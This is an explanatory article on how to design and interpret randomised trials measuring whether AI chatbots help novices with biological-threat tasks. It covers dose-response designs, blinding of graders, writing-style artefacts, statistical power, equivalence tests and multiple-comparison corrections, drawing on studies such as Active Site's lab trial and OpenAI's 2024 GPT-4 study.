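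Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to answer three questions about the threat. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two could use only the web. Esvelt himself also questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, trying not to give the answers away. After 15 minutes he submitted each model's own summary for grading.

| Source of the answers | Score out of 100 |
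|---|---|
| A magazine article from 2010, as a web baseline | 36 |
| Two biologists with the web only | 43.5 on average |
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and the web | 28.5 on average |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |

The 75-point gap between the models is too large to dismiss. Esvelt is right that Sonnet was the more capable model, but it is uncertain how much of the gap came from capability. He had to respond to whatever each model wrote, so the two conversations went in different directions, and he acknowledges that he can't be confident both models got equal help. He also knew the answers, which let him steer Sonnet away from irrelevant topics. Using a fixed script, or several testers who don't know which model they are questioning, would remove most of this difference in help. Sonnet also did the grading, and a model may give higher grades to answers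 written in its own style.

The biologists with Sonnet, however, did no better than those without it, although a comparison with only two people is almost no evidence about uplift. They tended to accept Sonnet's first, mistaken claims, whereas Esvelt kept asking for examples and for a second look. As a result, Esvelt scored 80 with Sonnet, while the biologists who used it averaged 28.5.

Esvelt proposes that models pass through four stages. In the first, a model can't explain a threat even to an expert who already knows about it. In the second, it can explain the threat to that expert, in the third to experts who don't know about it, and in the fourth to unskilled people. If he is right, novices would get no benefit from better models until some threshold, after which the benefit might come quickly. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he had no example of a model at either of the last two stages.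 He also warns that a new model could skip a stage, which would make the stages less useful as an early warning.

### Assigning the dose at random

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also randomly assigned people to graded doses of an AI model's behaviour, in a study of how people respond to chatbots that try to befriend them (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The same method applies to uplift trials.

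Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by multiplying the vector by a different number from −1 to +1 each time and adding the result to the model's activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with the model behaving as usual at zero. They preferred steering to written instructions because participants can't easily talk the model out of it.

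They then checked the dose in a calibration study with 297 people. The model seemed steadily more eager for a relationship as the multiplier rose, and its answers remained coherent. Without this check, a flat result could have meant that the five versions barely differed, and a drop at the highest setting could have meant that the steering had garbled the text.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on 0-to-100 scales and shows the shape of the curve across all five settings.

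| Outcome | Warm minus cold versions | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +7.4 | Highest at a moderately warm setting |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Highest at a moderately warm setting |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 | Steady rise |
| Choosing to say goodbye to the model at the end | No significant difference | Highest at a moderately warm setting, but also raised at the coldest |
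| How helpful people found the model | +0.2, not significant | No clear effect of warmth |

Comparing the averages for the warm and cold versions hid warmth's effect on how often people said goodbye, because people also said goodbye often to the coldest model. A trial with only two versions might have found that warmth increased goodbyes, reduced them or made no difference, depending on which two the researchers had picked.

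Helpfulness ratings work somewhat like a negative control. If people had simply rated a friendlier chatbot higher on everything, its helpfulness ratings should have risen with the others. They didn't, so the other increases are less likely to reflect a general preference for the friendlier chatbot. The control is imperfect because warmth could change how helpful a model actually is.

Kirk and colleagues also compared the four-week participants with 1,506 people who had a single conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in the four-week group. The researchers had randomly assigned the AI's level of warmth, but not which of the two studies people took part in, so they rightly don't treat this difference as causal.

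This design would be much more expensive in laboratory trials. Dividing Active Site's 153 participants among five settings would leave about 30 in each, and a 65% success rate would then have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI* that randomised trials of how AI design affects people are becoming more common but are still rare because they cost so much. Online tasks or short written ones are a more realistic place to start.

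### What a gradient can't prove

Random assignment ensures that the dose caused the gradient, but the dose may have worked through something other than useful knowledge. If graders reward length and every extra question makes a plan longer, scores will rise with the dose even if all the added text is padding. The clumping molecules that misled drug companies also produced gradients, often steep ones, because more clumps form at higher concentrations.

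When the dose is the capability of the model, test leakage could produce a gradient too. A larger model may have memorized more of its training data, and a newer one may have been trained after the test became public. Scores could then rise from a small model to a large one without any difference in real ability. Such a gradient should disappear with new or reworded questions.

A gradient can also arise by chance, especially when researchers test for one in thousands of cases. *A Hybrid Experimental and in silico Platform for ITPK1 Chemical Probe Discovery* describes a screen of 9,856 molecules at several concentrations, which yielded 48 apparent inhibitors of an enzyme. Retesting at more closely spaced doses confirmed only 18 of the 48, and only 12 of those were specific to the enzyme. An evaluator who tries many tasks, models and measures of use should expect some gradients to disappear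 in a second trial.

### What a flat result can't disprove

The absence of a gradient is also ambiguous. The next table shows invented success rates for five kinds of dose-response.

| Shape | No questions | 10 questions | 40 questions | 160 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 20% | 27% | 34% | 41% |
| Threshold | 20% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Saturation | 20% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Rise and fall | 20% | 35% | 45% | 30% |
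| No effect | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A trial that compared only 10 and 40 questions would show no difference in success rate between them in the rows for a threshold, saturation and no effect. Yet in the threshold and saturation rows, the model can more than double the success rate.

A threshold can arise when a task has many steps and people must get all of them right to succeed. Help with half the steps then makes no visible difference to final success. Measuring progress through the steps, as Hong and colleagues did, can reveal an effect below the threshold. Saturation can occur when a single good explanation solves the problem and further questions add nothing.

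Performance may rise with AI use and then fall. A participant who keeps asking questions after getting useful answers may receive contradictory suggestions and abandon a method that was working, or use up time needed for laboratory work. A straight line fitted to such data could have a slope near zero even though the model helps a great deal at moderate doses. Researchers should therefore plot the result at each dose before summarising the data with one slope.

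Including a group without AI helps separate saturation from no effect, and including a very high dose can reveal a threshold. But an artefact can look exactly like saturation. If graders recognise chatbot text and give it a fixed bonus of 25 points, scores will jump between zero and ten questions to the chatbot, then stay flat as the number of questions increases. A second task that the model can't affect helps distinguish the artefact from real saturation in some cases.

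### A trial with four query limits

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 400 novices to four groups of 100. Each person may ask a model up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 questions, depending on their group. Everyone has four hours and a search engine to write an explanation of why a harmless experiment failed. The researchers then switch the model off, and everyone writes a summary of a short film on an unrelated subject. The same graders mark both pieces of writing out of 100 without knowing anyone's question limit.

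The film summary is the negative-control task, so its scores should not depend on the limit. If they do, better writers may have been assigned by chance to the groups with higher limits, or people in those groups may have felt favoured and tried harder.

| Question limit | Average score, failed experiment | Average score, film summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 39 | 64 |
| 20 | 43 | 63 |
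| 30 | 52 | 67 |
| Slope per ten questions | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Researchers calculate the slope of the straight line that best fits the four averages. They subtract the mean limit, 15, from each limit, which gives −15, −5, 5 and 15. They then multiply each difference by the average score at that limit, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared differences, 500. For the failed experiment, this gives (−450 − 195 + 215 + 780) / 500 = 0.70 points per question, or 7 points per ten questions. The same calculation for the film summary gives 2 points per ten questions.

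If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval is 5.2 to 8.8 for the first slope and 0.2 to 3.8 for the second. The second interval excludes zero, which suggests that something besides the model's help varied with the limit. Subtracting the second slope from the first leaves 5 points per ten questions, with an interval of 3.2 to 6.8 if a person's two scores at a given limit have a correlation of 0.5. The model very probably helped, but by less than the first column suggests.

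If the film summaries had shown a slope of 6.5, the difference would have been only 0.5, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.3. The scores for the failed experiment would have looked as impressive, but the trial would have provided hardly any evidence of uplift.

Extra effort might add more points to a film summary than to a difficult diagnosis of a failed experiment. Subtracting the full 2 points would then remove some of the model's real effect. The film summary also can't reveal artefacts caused by the model's own text, because nobody used the model to write it. For example, if graders reward polished prose, only the failed-experiment scores will rise, so the answers would still need a common format.

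Spreading people over four limits makes the estimate of the slope somewhat less precise. If the relationship is a straight line, testing 222 people, half with no questions and half with 30, would estimate the slope as precisely as this trial does with 400. Using four limits, however, makes it possible to check whether the relationship is a straight line. Here the averages rise by 9, 4 and 9 points, but each has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the unevenness may be due to chance.

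The limits also have to change how much help people use. If people who may ask 20 questions use 15 on average, and those who may ask 30 use 16, the two groups have received almost the same dose and their scores will be similar. The curve will then seem to level off because the dose barely increased. A small pilot can show how many questions people want to ask, so researchers can set most of the limits below that number. In the main trial, they should report how many questions each group used but compare people by the limit they were assigned. Regrouping them by the number they actually asked would bring back the problem of strugglers and able users.

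## Can participants or graders create the effect?

Researchers in a drug trial can give some patients a sugar pill so that patients don't know whether they received the drug. A chatbot has no such substitute, because participants find out whether they have one as soon as they ask a question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' expectations may therefore have affected the results. It is easier to keep graders from knowing who had a chatbot, but they may be able to tell from the writing.

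### Hope and disappointment

Participants who know which group they are in may change how hard they work. Control participants who had hoped for a chatbot may give up sooner, which lowers the base rate and makes the uplift look larger. Others may try harder to prove they can manage without one, which makes it look smaller. In the AI group, confidence in the model may keep people trying after several failures, or it may make them careless because they expect the model to do the work.

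If a chatbot makes novices persevere, it would probably do the same for someone planning an attack, so the extra perseverance is a real part of the uplift. Control participants' disappointment at not getting a chatbot is an artefact of the trial, because people outside it haven't just been randomly assigned to go without one.

In surveys by Hong and colleagues during Active Site's trial, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the control group became more confident that AI would have helped them. If disappointment had strongly influenced the controls, they should have put in less effort as they increasingly felt they were missing out. The table shows average answers to a standard workload questionnaire.

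| Rating | AI group, week 1 | Control group, week 1 | AI group, week 8 | Control group, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Mental demand | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Own performance | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The controls reported slightly more effort than the AI group in the last week, and chance could easily explain the difference. This is some evidence against widespread discouragement, although people who have stopped trying may not admit it. The groups differed more in how they rated their own performance. The published table doesn't state whether a higher number means better. If it does, the AI group may have been more optimistic from the first week, or it may really have been doing better.

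The warm-up exercise in measuring liquids has the same ambiguity. The typical participant passed it after about two days in the AI group and three in the control group, with a median of five attempts and eight attempts respectively. The models may have given good advice on technique, or participants in the AI group may have taken more care because they expected to succeed, since this was early in the trial, when they still had more faith in the models.

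Disappointment could have played a larger part in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI, so they knew each time what they were missing. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to struggle with a hard question when they would have a chatbot for the next one. Their scores without AI barely improved as they worked, either because a search engine couldn't help or because they had stopped trying.

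Participants' impressions can't settle such questions. In the same study, participants who said they were 100% sure of an answer scored only about 45% with AI and about 35% without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group an interface with the same layout but no working AI features. This rules out differences in design, but participants can still tell that they don't have the chatbot. The paper also recommends logging active time, idle time and revisions, so that researchers can see whether one group worked more. Researchers could promise the control group access to the model after the trial, which might reduce their disappointment.

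Measuring everyone's expectations before group assignment would also help. Active Site collected its baseline surveys in the fifth session, when people already knew their group, so the surveys can't measure what they had expected beforehand. At that point, the two groups rated the usefulness of language models similarly, at 3.8 out of 5 in the AI group and 4.0 in the control group.

### How writing style reveals the group

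Zhang and colleagues compared the written responses of people with and without AI. Responses written with AI were about 38 words longer on average, and the share containing step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher. They also used more connecting words, such as "therefore", and were slightly less clear, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Lists alone would help a grader modestly in guessing which group a response came from. Suppose a grader reads equal numbers of responses from both groups and guesses "AI" whenever there is a list and "control" otherwise. If a share *a* of the AI group's responses and a share *b* of the control group's contain a list, the grader is right with probability (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. If *a* is 22 percentage points higher than *b*, the grader is right 61% of the time, however common lists are overall. A grader who also notices length and phrasing would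 probably do better.

These clues matter only if they affect the scores. Suppose graders guess the group correctly with probability *q* and give *d* extra points to any plan they believe had AI help. The AI group then receives *d* × *q* extra points on average and the control group receives *d* × (1 − *q*), so the measured uplift rises by *d* × (2*q* − 1). With a bonus of 5 points, guessing right 61% of the time adds 1.1 points to the measured uplift, and guessing right 90% of the time adds 4. Graders who distrust chatbots would subtract points instead.

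Graders can also reward fluent or long writing even when they aren't thinking about AI. This matters less for Zhang and colleagues' main results, because most of their written tests were multiple-choice with an answer key. It matters much more when experts grade whole plans, as they did for Amazon.

### Amazon's expert panels

Gupta and colleagues had 67 experts grade the plans without telling them who had used the model. At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan independently. If two scores differed by three or more points on an eleven-point scale, or by 30 or more points on a scale of 0 to 100%, another expert graded the plan. The researchers then averaged the scores.

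They also tried to make the plans look alike. After seeing a sample plan, everyone filled in the same form in the first person and future tense. Facilitators checked each plan and deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me". The model appeared under an invented name, so participants' opinions of Amazon or its products couldn't influence them.

A shared form hides some clues but leaves others, such as length and vocabulary. Grading is also harder because one criterion, completeness, legitimately rewards detail. The instructions told experts not to mark down short bullet points that covered the necessary steps, which protects people who write briefly. But a chatbot can produce a lot of plausible detail in seconds, and an expert has to decide how much of it is substance.

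Adjudication doesn't correct a bias that graders share. If one expert gives a plan 4 and another gives it 7, a third opinion reduces the influence of a careless or unusually harsh grader. But if both experts like polished prose, they will give similar scores and nobody will call in a third. Averaging their scores doesn't remove the shared preference either.

Gupta and colleagues don't report whether the experts could tell which plans had involved the model, but their results provide an indirect check. The technical experts for radiology and for the nuclear scenario were largely the same, and participants in both domains used the same model and form. If these experts had rewarded the style of a chatbot, the nuclear plans should have shown uplift too. Only the radiology plans showed material uplift, so a general preference for AI-assisted writing is unlikely to explain that result. The check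 isn't conclusive, because style might matter more in one scenario than in the other.

### Testing the graders

Evaluators can easily test blinding by asking graders to guess which group each plan came from. Graders should guess only after submitting all their scores, because the question would make them look for signs of AI. With 100 plans, half from each group, pure guessing would give between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95% of the time, so 75 correct answers would show that the graders could tell the groups apart.

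Correct guesses about which plans came from the AI group don't show how graders could tell. If the model helps, the AI group's plans are better, and a grader who assumes that good plans come from people with AI will often be right. Researchers can check this by comparing only plans with similar scores. If graders still guess well, something other than quality is revealing the group. Asking graders to explain each guess may help identify it.

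Decoys measure the effect of style more directly. An editor rewrites some of the control group's plans in the style of a chatbot and some of the AI group's plans in plain language, without changing their content. Different experts then grade the original and rewritten versions of each plan. The results below are invented.

| Content | Plain style | Chatbot style |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's plans | 40 | 46 |
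| AI group's plans | 45 | 51 |

An ordinary study would compare the control group's plainly written plans with the AI group's chatbot-style plans and report an uplift of 11 points. The decoys show that 6 of those points come from style and 5 from content.

Putting all the plans into one format, the equivalent of the detergent test in drug screening, removes the style bonus only if the editor changes nothing else. An AI editor may also correct mistakes or fill gaps, which would improve weak plans more than strong ones and could hide some of the real uplift. Researchers can check for this by planting errors in the plans and counting how many remain after editing.

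The grading workload limits all of this. Amazon's study produced about 700 plans, counting revised ones separately. At least four ratings per plan comes to roughly 2,800 ratings, and adding decoys equal to a tenth of the plans would require about 280 more.

### Active Site's blinding, step by step

Active Site avoided most of the problems with writing style by judging laboratory samples instead of written plans. For example, an instrument counted the living cells, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. But people still had to handle the samples and decide what counted as success. Hong and colleagues describe how they kept those people from knowing which group each sample came from.

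1. An independent statistician made the draw with random numbers from a public source run by a US government institute. The team had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result.
2. Each participant received a secret code, such as WZQZ, for submitting samples, and a nickname, such as Wise Wolf, for everything else.
3. Two coordinators acted as "sample couriers". They knew the groups but took no part in designing the study, assessing samples or analysing data.
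4. The samples went to the assessors in batches that mixed both groups, so the time of arrival gave nothing away.
5. The analysts wrote their plan and their code before they learned who was in which group.

The couriers were necessary because the groups worked in separate rooms, so anyone who saw where a sample came from would have known its group. A separate three-person committee, which also didn't know which group each participant was in, decided who had attended often enough to count as a regular attender.

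Blinding mattered when Active Site's team changed the threshold for success in virus production after the trial. The team had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold reliably, so it lowered the threshold to a fifth of that level, to match what its own staff could achieve. It made this change before unblinding. Researchers who knew which group each participant was in could have chosen a threshold that favoured the result they wanted.

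Physical measurements cover only what the instrument detects, and they can't be used to judge a plan for an attack. They also don't remove the effect of participants' expectations. If people in the AI group take more care because they are hopeful, their dishes really will contain more living cells.

### AI models as graders

Expert graders are expensive, which is a reason to use AI models instead. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future studies could have AI systems give preliminary scores, which experts would then check. They warn that this could introduce systematic bias and would need careful comparison with grading by humans alone. For example, if the AI graders preferred AI-written text, they would inflate the measured uplift, because the AI group submits more of it.

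Uplift studies provide little evidence on whether AI graders favour their own writing. Esvelt had Claude Sonnet 3.5 grade its own answers, but without human grades for comparison, we can't tell whether it favoured them. Zhang and colleagues used language models to help describe the style and tone of responses, without telling the models which group had written them. Accuracy scores didn't depend on these models. Withholding the group label may do little to prevent favouritism if a model can recognise its own writing.

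Evaluators can look for the bias by having an AI model and a human panel grade the same plans. Suppose the humans give the AI group 5 points more than the control group, and the model gives it 12 points more. The extra 7 points could come from a bias toward AI-written text, or from strengths that the model detected and the humans missed. Having the model grade the decoys would help distinguish these explanations, because if its score rises when only the style changes, it is rewarding style. Letting experts correct the model's scores is a weaker safeguard, since experts who have just seen a score of 80 may hesitate to give 50.

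### Organisers, funders and critics

The people who run uplift studies often have an interest in the result. Amazon tested its own model, and a finding of no uplift would have made release easier. Biosecurity organisations have more reason to exist if the threat is real. Companies that release open-weight models benefit from evidence that it isn't, and some critics of the field work for such companies. Such an interest doesn't make a result wrong, but a result that goes against it, such as Amazon's radiology finding, is more credible.

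Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies also helped with the design and operations. The funders' most sensitive role was on the advisory board, where the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative. The board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Someone has to check such a paper for dangerous details, but promising in advance to publish the main result, whatever it was, would have ruled out the suspicion that a funder could withhold it.

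Pre-registration is one protection against such interests. Researchers publish their choice of main outcome and analysis before they see the data. Active Site registered its trial before participants began, and registered a detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts still didn't know who was in which group. The plan changed the main statistical test because too few people had succeeded for the original one to be suitable.

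Without a registered outcome, a team could have led with the trial's cell-culture results to argue for uplift, or with its molecular-cloning results to argue for safety. Hong and colleagues report both, but because they registered the main outcome beforehand, readers know it was success at all three core tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that pre-registration improves credibility only if researchers follow the plan and report any departures from it. Pre-registration also can't repair a poor design. Amazon set its decision rule in advance, but the rule couldn't separate the model's help from the extra time people had to revise their plans.

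Forecasts provide a different kind of protection, because they record what people expected before anyone could claim the result was obvious. In a companion study to Active Site's trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast the success rates for the three core tasks. Active Site had also assumed certain rates when deciding how many people to recruit.

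| | Control group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points |
| Experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes both predictions. The organisers had planned for a large benefit and reported none, so their expectations are unlikely to have produced the result. The forecasts also make it harder to argue that everyone knew novices would fail with or without AI.

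Organisers could also ask critics to forecast the result and say what they would conclude from each possible outcome. Someone who has said in advance that a 15-point difference would change their mind can't easily dismiss one later as an artefact. But accurate forecasts don't prove that a study is sound. If everyone expects uplift and graders give chatbot prose higher marks, the result can match the forecasts even if the chatbot didn't make participants more capable.

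## How much evidence does a positive or a null result carry?

Even a trial without artefacts can produce a wrong result by chance, and small trials often do. Researchers decide beforehand how much of this risk to accept. The significance level is the chance of a positive result when the model makes no difference, and most researchers set it at 5%. Power is the chance of a positive result when the model has an effect of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%.

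### Power and sample size

To compare two success rates, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is the base rate and p1 is the success rate with AI. The normal distribution gives zα = 1.96 for a 5% significance level and zβ = 0.84 for 80% power, so the first term is about 7.85. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p1 and p0, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

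If 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.5, or 79 people per group. The table gives group sizes for other pairs of rates.

| Base rate | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 79 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 291 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | 197 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 318 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2,316 |

AI doubles the success rate in four of the five rows, but detecting the doubling takes about 30 times as many people when the base rate is 1% as when it is 20%. This is a problem for uplift research because the most realistic tasks are long and difficult, and few novices complete them.

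### Why Active Site's trial had too little power

Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations of the three core tasks to choose the size of Active Site's laboratory trial. They assumed a success rate for each task and assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production.

| Task | Assumed, control group | Assumed, AI group | Observed, control group | Observed, AI group |
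|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the assumed success rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. This calculation was for a one-sided test, which needs fewer people because it looks only for a benefit from AI. The team enrolled 153 participants, close to its target of 160. The problem was the success rate assumed for the control group, which was almost exactly right for cell culture but more than three times too high for the other two tasks. The main outcome required success at all three tasks, so it was very rare.

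After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the control group's actual success rate and got about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%, from a base rate of 6.6%. If AI had nearly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two-thirds of the time. An 80% chance of detecting an exact doubling would have required 318 people per group, or about 250 with a one-sided test like Active Site's.

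Low power also makes positive results misleading, because only an exaggerated effect can reach significance. Five people in the control group completed all three tasks. A significant result would have required at least 13 people in the AI group to do the same, which is 17% of the group and about 2.6 times the control group's rate. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, any significant result against those five successes would have overstated the effect. This problem, called the winner's curse, is a reason to distrust the size of an effect from a very small trial, even when the effect is real.

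### What a null result can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant is usually compatible with some uplift as well as with none, and the confidence interval shows how much. For Active Site's main outcome, the interval excluded the large benefit the team had planned for, but not a doubling of the control group's low success rate. RAND's 2024 study, with only 12 plans, also couldn't rule out some uplift.

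An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. Researchers choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and then test whether the true effect is smaller than the margin. For a safety decision, only a harmful increase matters, so they need only check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin. For Active Site's main outcome, the upper end was 6.9 percentage points, so the result would have passed with a margin of 10 points and failed with a margin of 5.

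The main advantage of an equivalence test is that it reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, a developer that runs a small trial will probably find nothing significant and can report that it found no uplift. In an equivalence test, the same trial produces a wide interval and fails to show that the model is safe. Suppose AI truly makes no difference and the base rate is 6.6%. Using a one-sided 95% limit, a trial would need 77 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 10 points, and 305 per group to have the same chance of ruling out an increase of 5 points.

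Anthropic's 2025 limit for acceptable risk, a ratio of 2.8, is a margin of this kind. Claude Opus 4's ratio was below the limit, but the groups were so small that the upper end of any reasonable interval would have been above 2.8.

Contamination makes an equivalence test easier to pass, and so does a task whose scores can't reflect help. A narrow interval around zero is therefore reassuring only if the researchers also have evidence that neither problem occurred.

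Combining several tasks can give a tighter upper limit. In Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis, the risk ratio for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They write that the analysis probably rules out a benefit greater than 2.62-fold for a typical task. These limits apply to novices using mid-2025 AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk.

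### How likely is a positive result to be true?

The chance that a positive result is true depends on the significance level, the power of the trial and how plausible the effect was beforehand. A significance level of 5% therefore doesn't mean that a positive result has a 95% chance of being true.

Suppose researchers run 100 trials, each of a different model or task, and AI really helps in 10 of them. With 80% power, 8 of those 10 trials give a positive result. Of the 90 trials in which AI makes no difference, 5% also give a positive result, which is 4.5 on average. Only 8 of the 12.5 positive results are true, or 64%. If π is the share of trials in which the effect is real, the general formula is

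chance that a positive is true = (π × power) / [π × power + (1 − π) × significance level]

A similar calculation gives the chance that an effect exists despite a null result.

| Plausibility beforehand (π) | Power | Significance level | Chance that a positive is true | Chance of a real effect after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 10% | 36% | 5% | 44% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
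| 50% | 36% | 5% | 88% | 40% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.5% | 95% | 2% |

The fourth row resembles Active Site's situation for someone who thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that AI doubled the odds of success. If they knew only that a trial with 36% power had found no significant effect, they should lower that belief from 50% to 40%. They should lower it further here because the AI group did slightly worse than the control group, which is stronger evidence against a doubling than an improvement that just missed significance would have been.

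People will disagree about how plausible an effect is before they see the results. A good chatbot probably helps novices a little with a written biology task, since it helps with most written tasks. A fivefold increase in success at laboratory work is much less likely, so that claim needs stronger evidence.

The formula also covers only chance errors. Suppose artefacts such as biased grading raise the share of useless models that test positive from 5% to 20%. With a plausibility of 10% and 80% power, there would be 18 false positives for every 8 true ones, and a positive result would have only a 31% chance of being true. Recruiting more people would make this worse, because a grading bias, like real uplift, is more likely to produce a positive result in a larger trial.

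### OpenAI's 2024 study and the problem of many comparisons

OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on its statistical threshold. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology, and gave them written tasks covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts used a research-only version with weaker safeguards, so refusals were less of a problem than in RAND's study.

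Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and originality. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks. The table shows how much higher the average scores were with GPT-4, on a ten-point scale.

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, and it concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Critics objected to the correction.

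Such corrections are needed because each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If a model has no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the five outcomes would have to reach 1%. Testing five outcomes at five stages for both experts and students would make 50 comparisons, and each would have to reach 0.1%.

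The critics replied that the correction protects against the wrong error. Strictness makes sense in most research, where a false positive sends other scientists after an effect that doesn't exist. But in a safety test, a false negative could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and the correction makes false negatives more common. The critics also had reason to worry that the more outcomes a developer measures, the harder the rule makes it to detect a danger in any of them.

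Without a correction for multiple comparisons, anyone could look through dozens of comparisons, pick the most alarming one and claim that GPT-4 helps people make weapons. The agreement in direction among all four differences is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who writes an accurate answer will often write a complete one.

Suppose that 25 experts used GPT-4 and 25 didn't, and that their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). A gain of 0.88 points would then have a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected level of 1%. The correction changes whether researchers may call the gain significant, but it doesn't change the evidence. The estimate would still be 0.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.73.

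OpenAI's correction was therefore a reasonable guard against claiming uplift too easily, but the critics were right that a nonsignificant result on a strict test is not evidence of safety. An upper limit on the uplift would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model. With the invented figures, the experts could have gained as much as 1.7 points, and OpenAI would have had to explain whether that was dangerous.

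The study is also only weak evidence that experts gain more than students. Experts' accuracy rose by 0.63 points more than students', but each gain has its own margin of error. With the same standard deviation, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 1.8.

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute over correcting for multiple comparisons by choosing one main outcome in advance, as Active Site's team did, or by averaging related scores such as accuracy and completeness into one. The team did not correct the results for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too conservative because each task tests a distinct laboratory skill. The decision mattered for one result, the AI group's advantage in cell culture among regular attenders. Its p-value was 0.025, which would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual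 tasks that followed the warm-up, so the advantage is best treated as a promising lead.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasingly lenient thresholds. It aims to limit the share of positive results that are false, rather than prevent every false positive. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to their comparison of writing by people with and without AI, the p-value for the difference in clarity rose from 0.012 to 0.020, which was still significant. Benjamini–Hochberg seems a better compromise than Bonferroni for a safety evaluation with many outcomes, since a few false positives are tolerable if most positive results are real.

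### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for novel causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, whereas OpenAI's critics wanted a looser one. If a claim has a 10% chance of being true before the study and the study has 80% power, the stricter level raises the chance that a positive result is true from 64% to 95%.

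Keeping 80% power at the stricter significance level takes about 70% more people. Detecting an increase from 20% to 40% would require 134 people per group instead of 79, and detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require 539. Many uplift researchers could not run a trial that large. A trial kept at its original size would have about 50% power instead of 80%.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 trials of that original size.

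| | Level of 5% | Level of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect in 100 trials: missed | 20 | 50 |
| No effect in 900 trials: false alarms | 45 | 4.5 |

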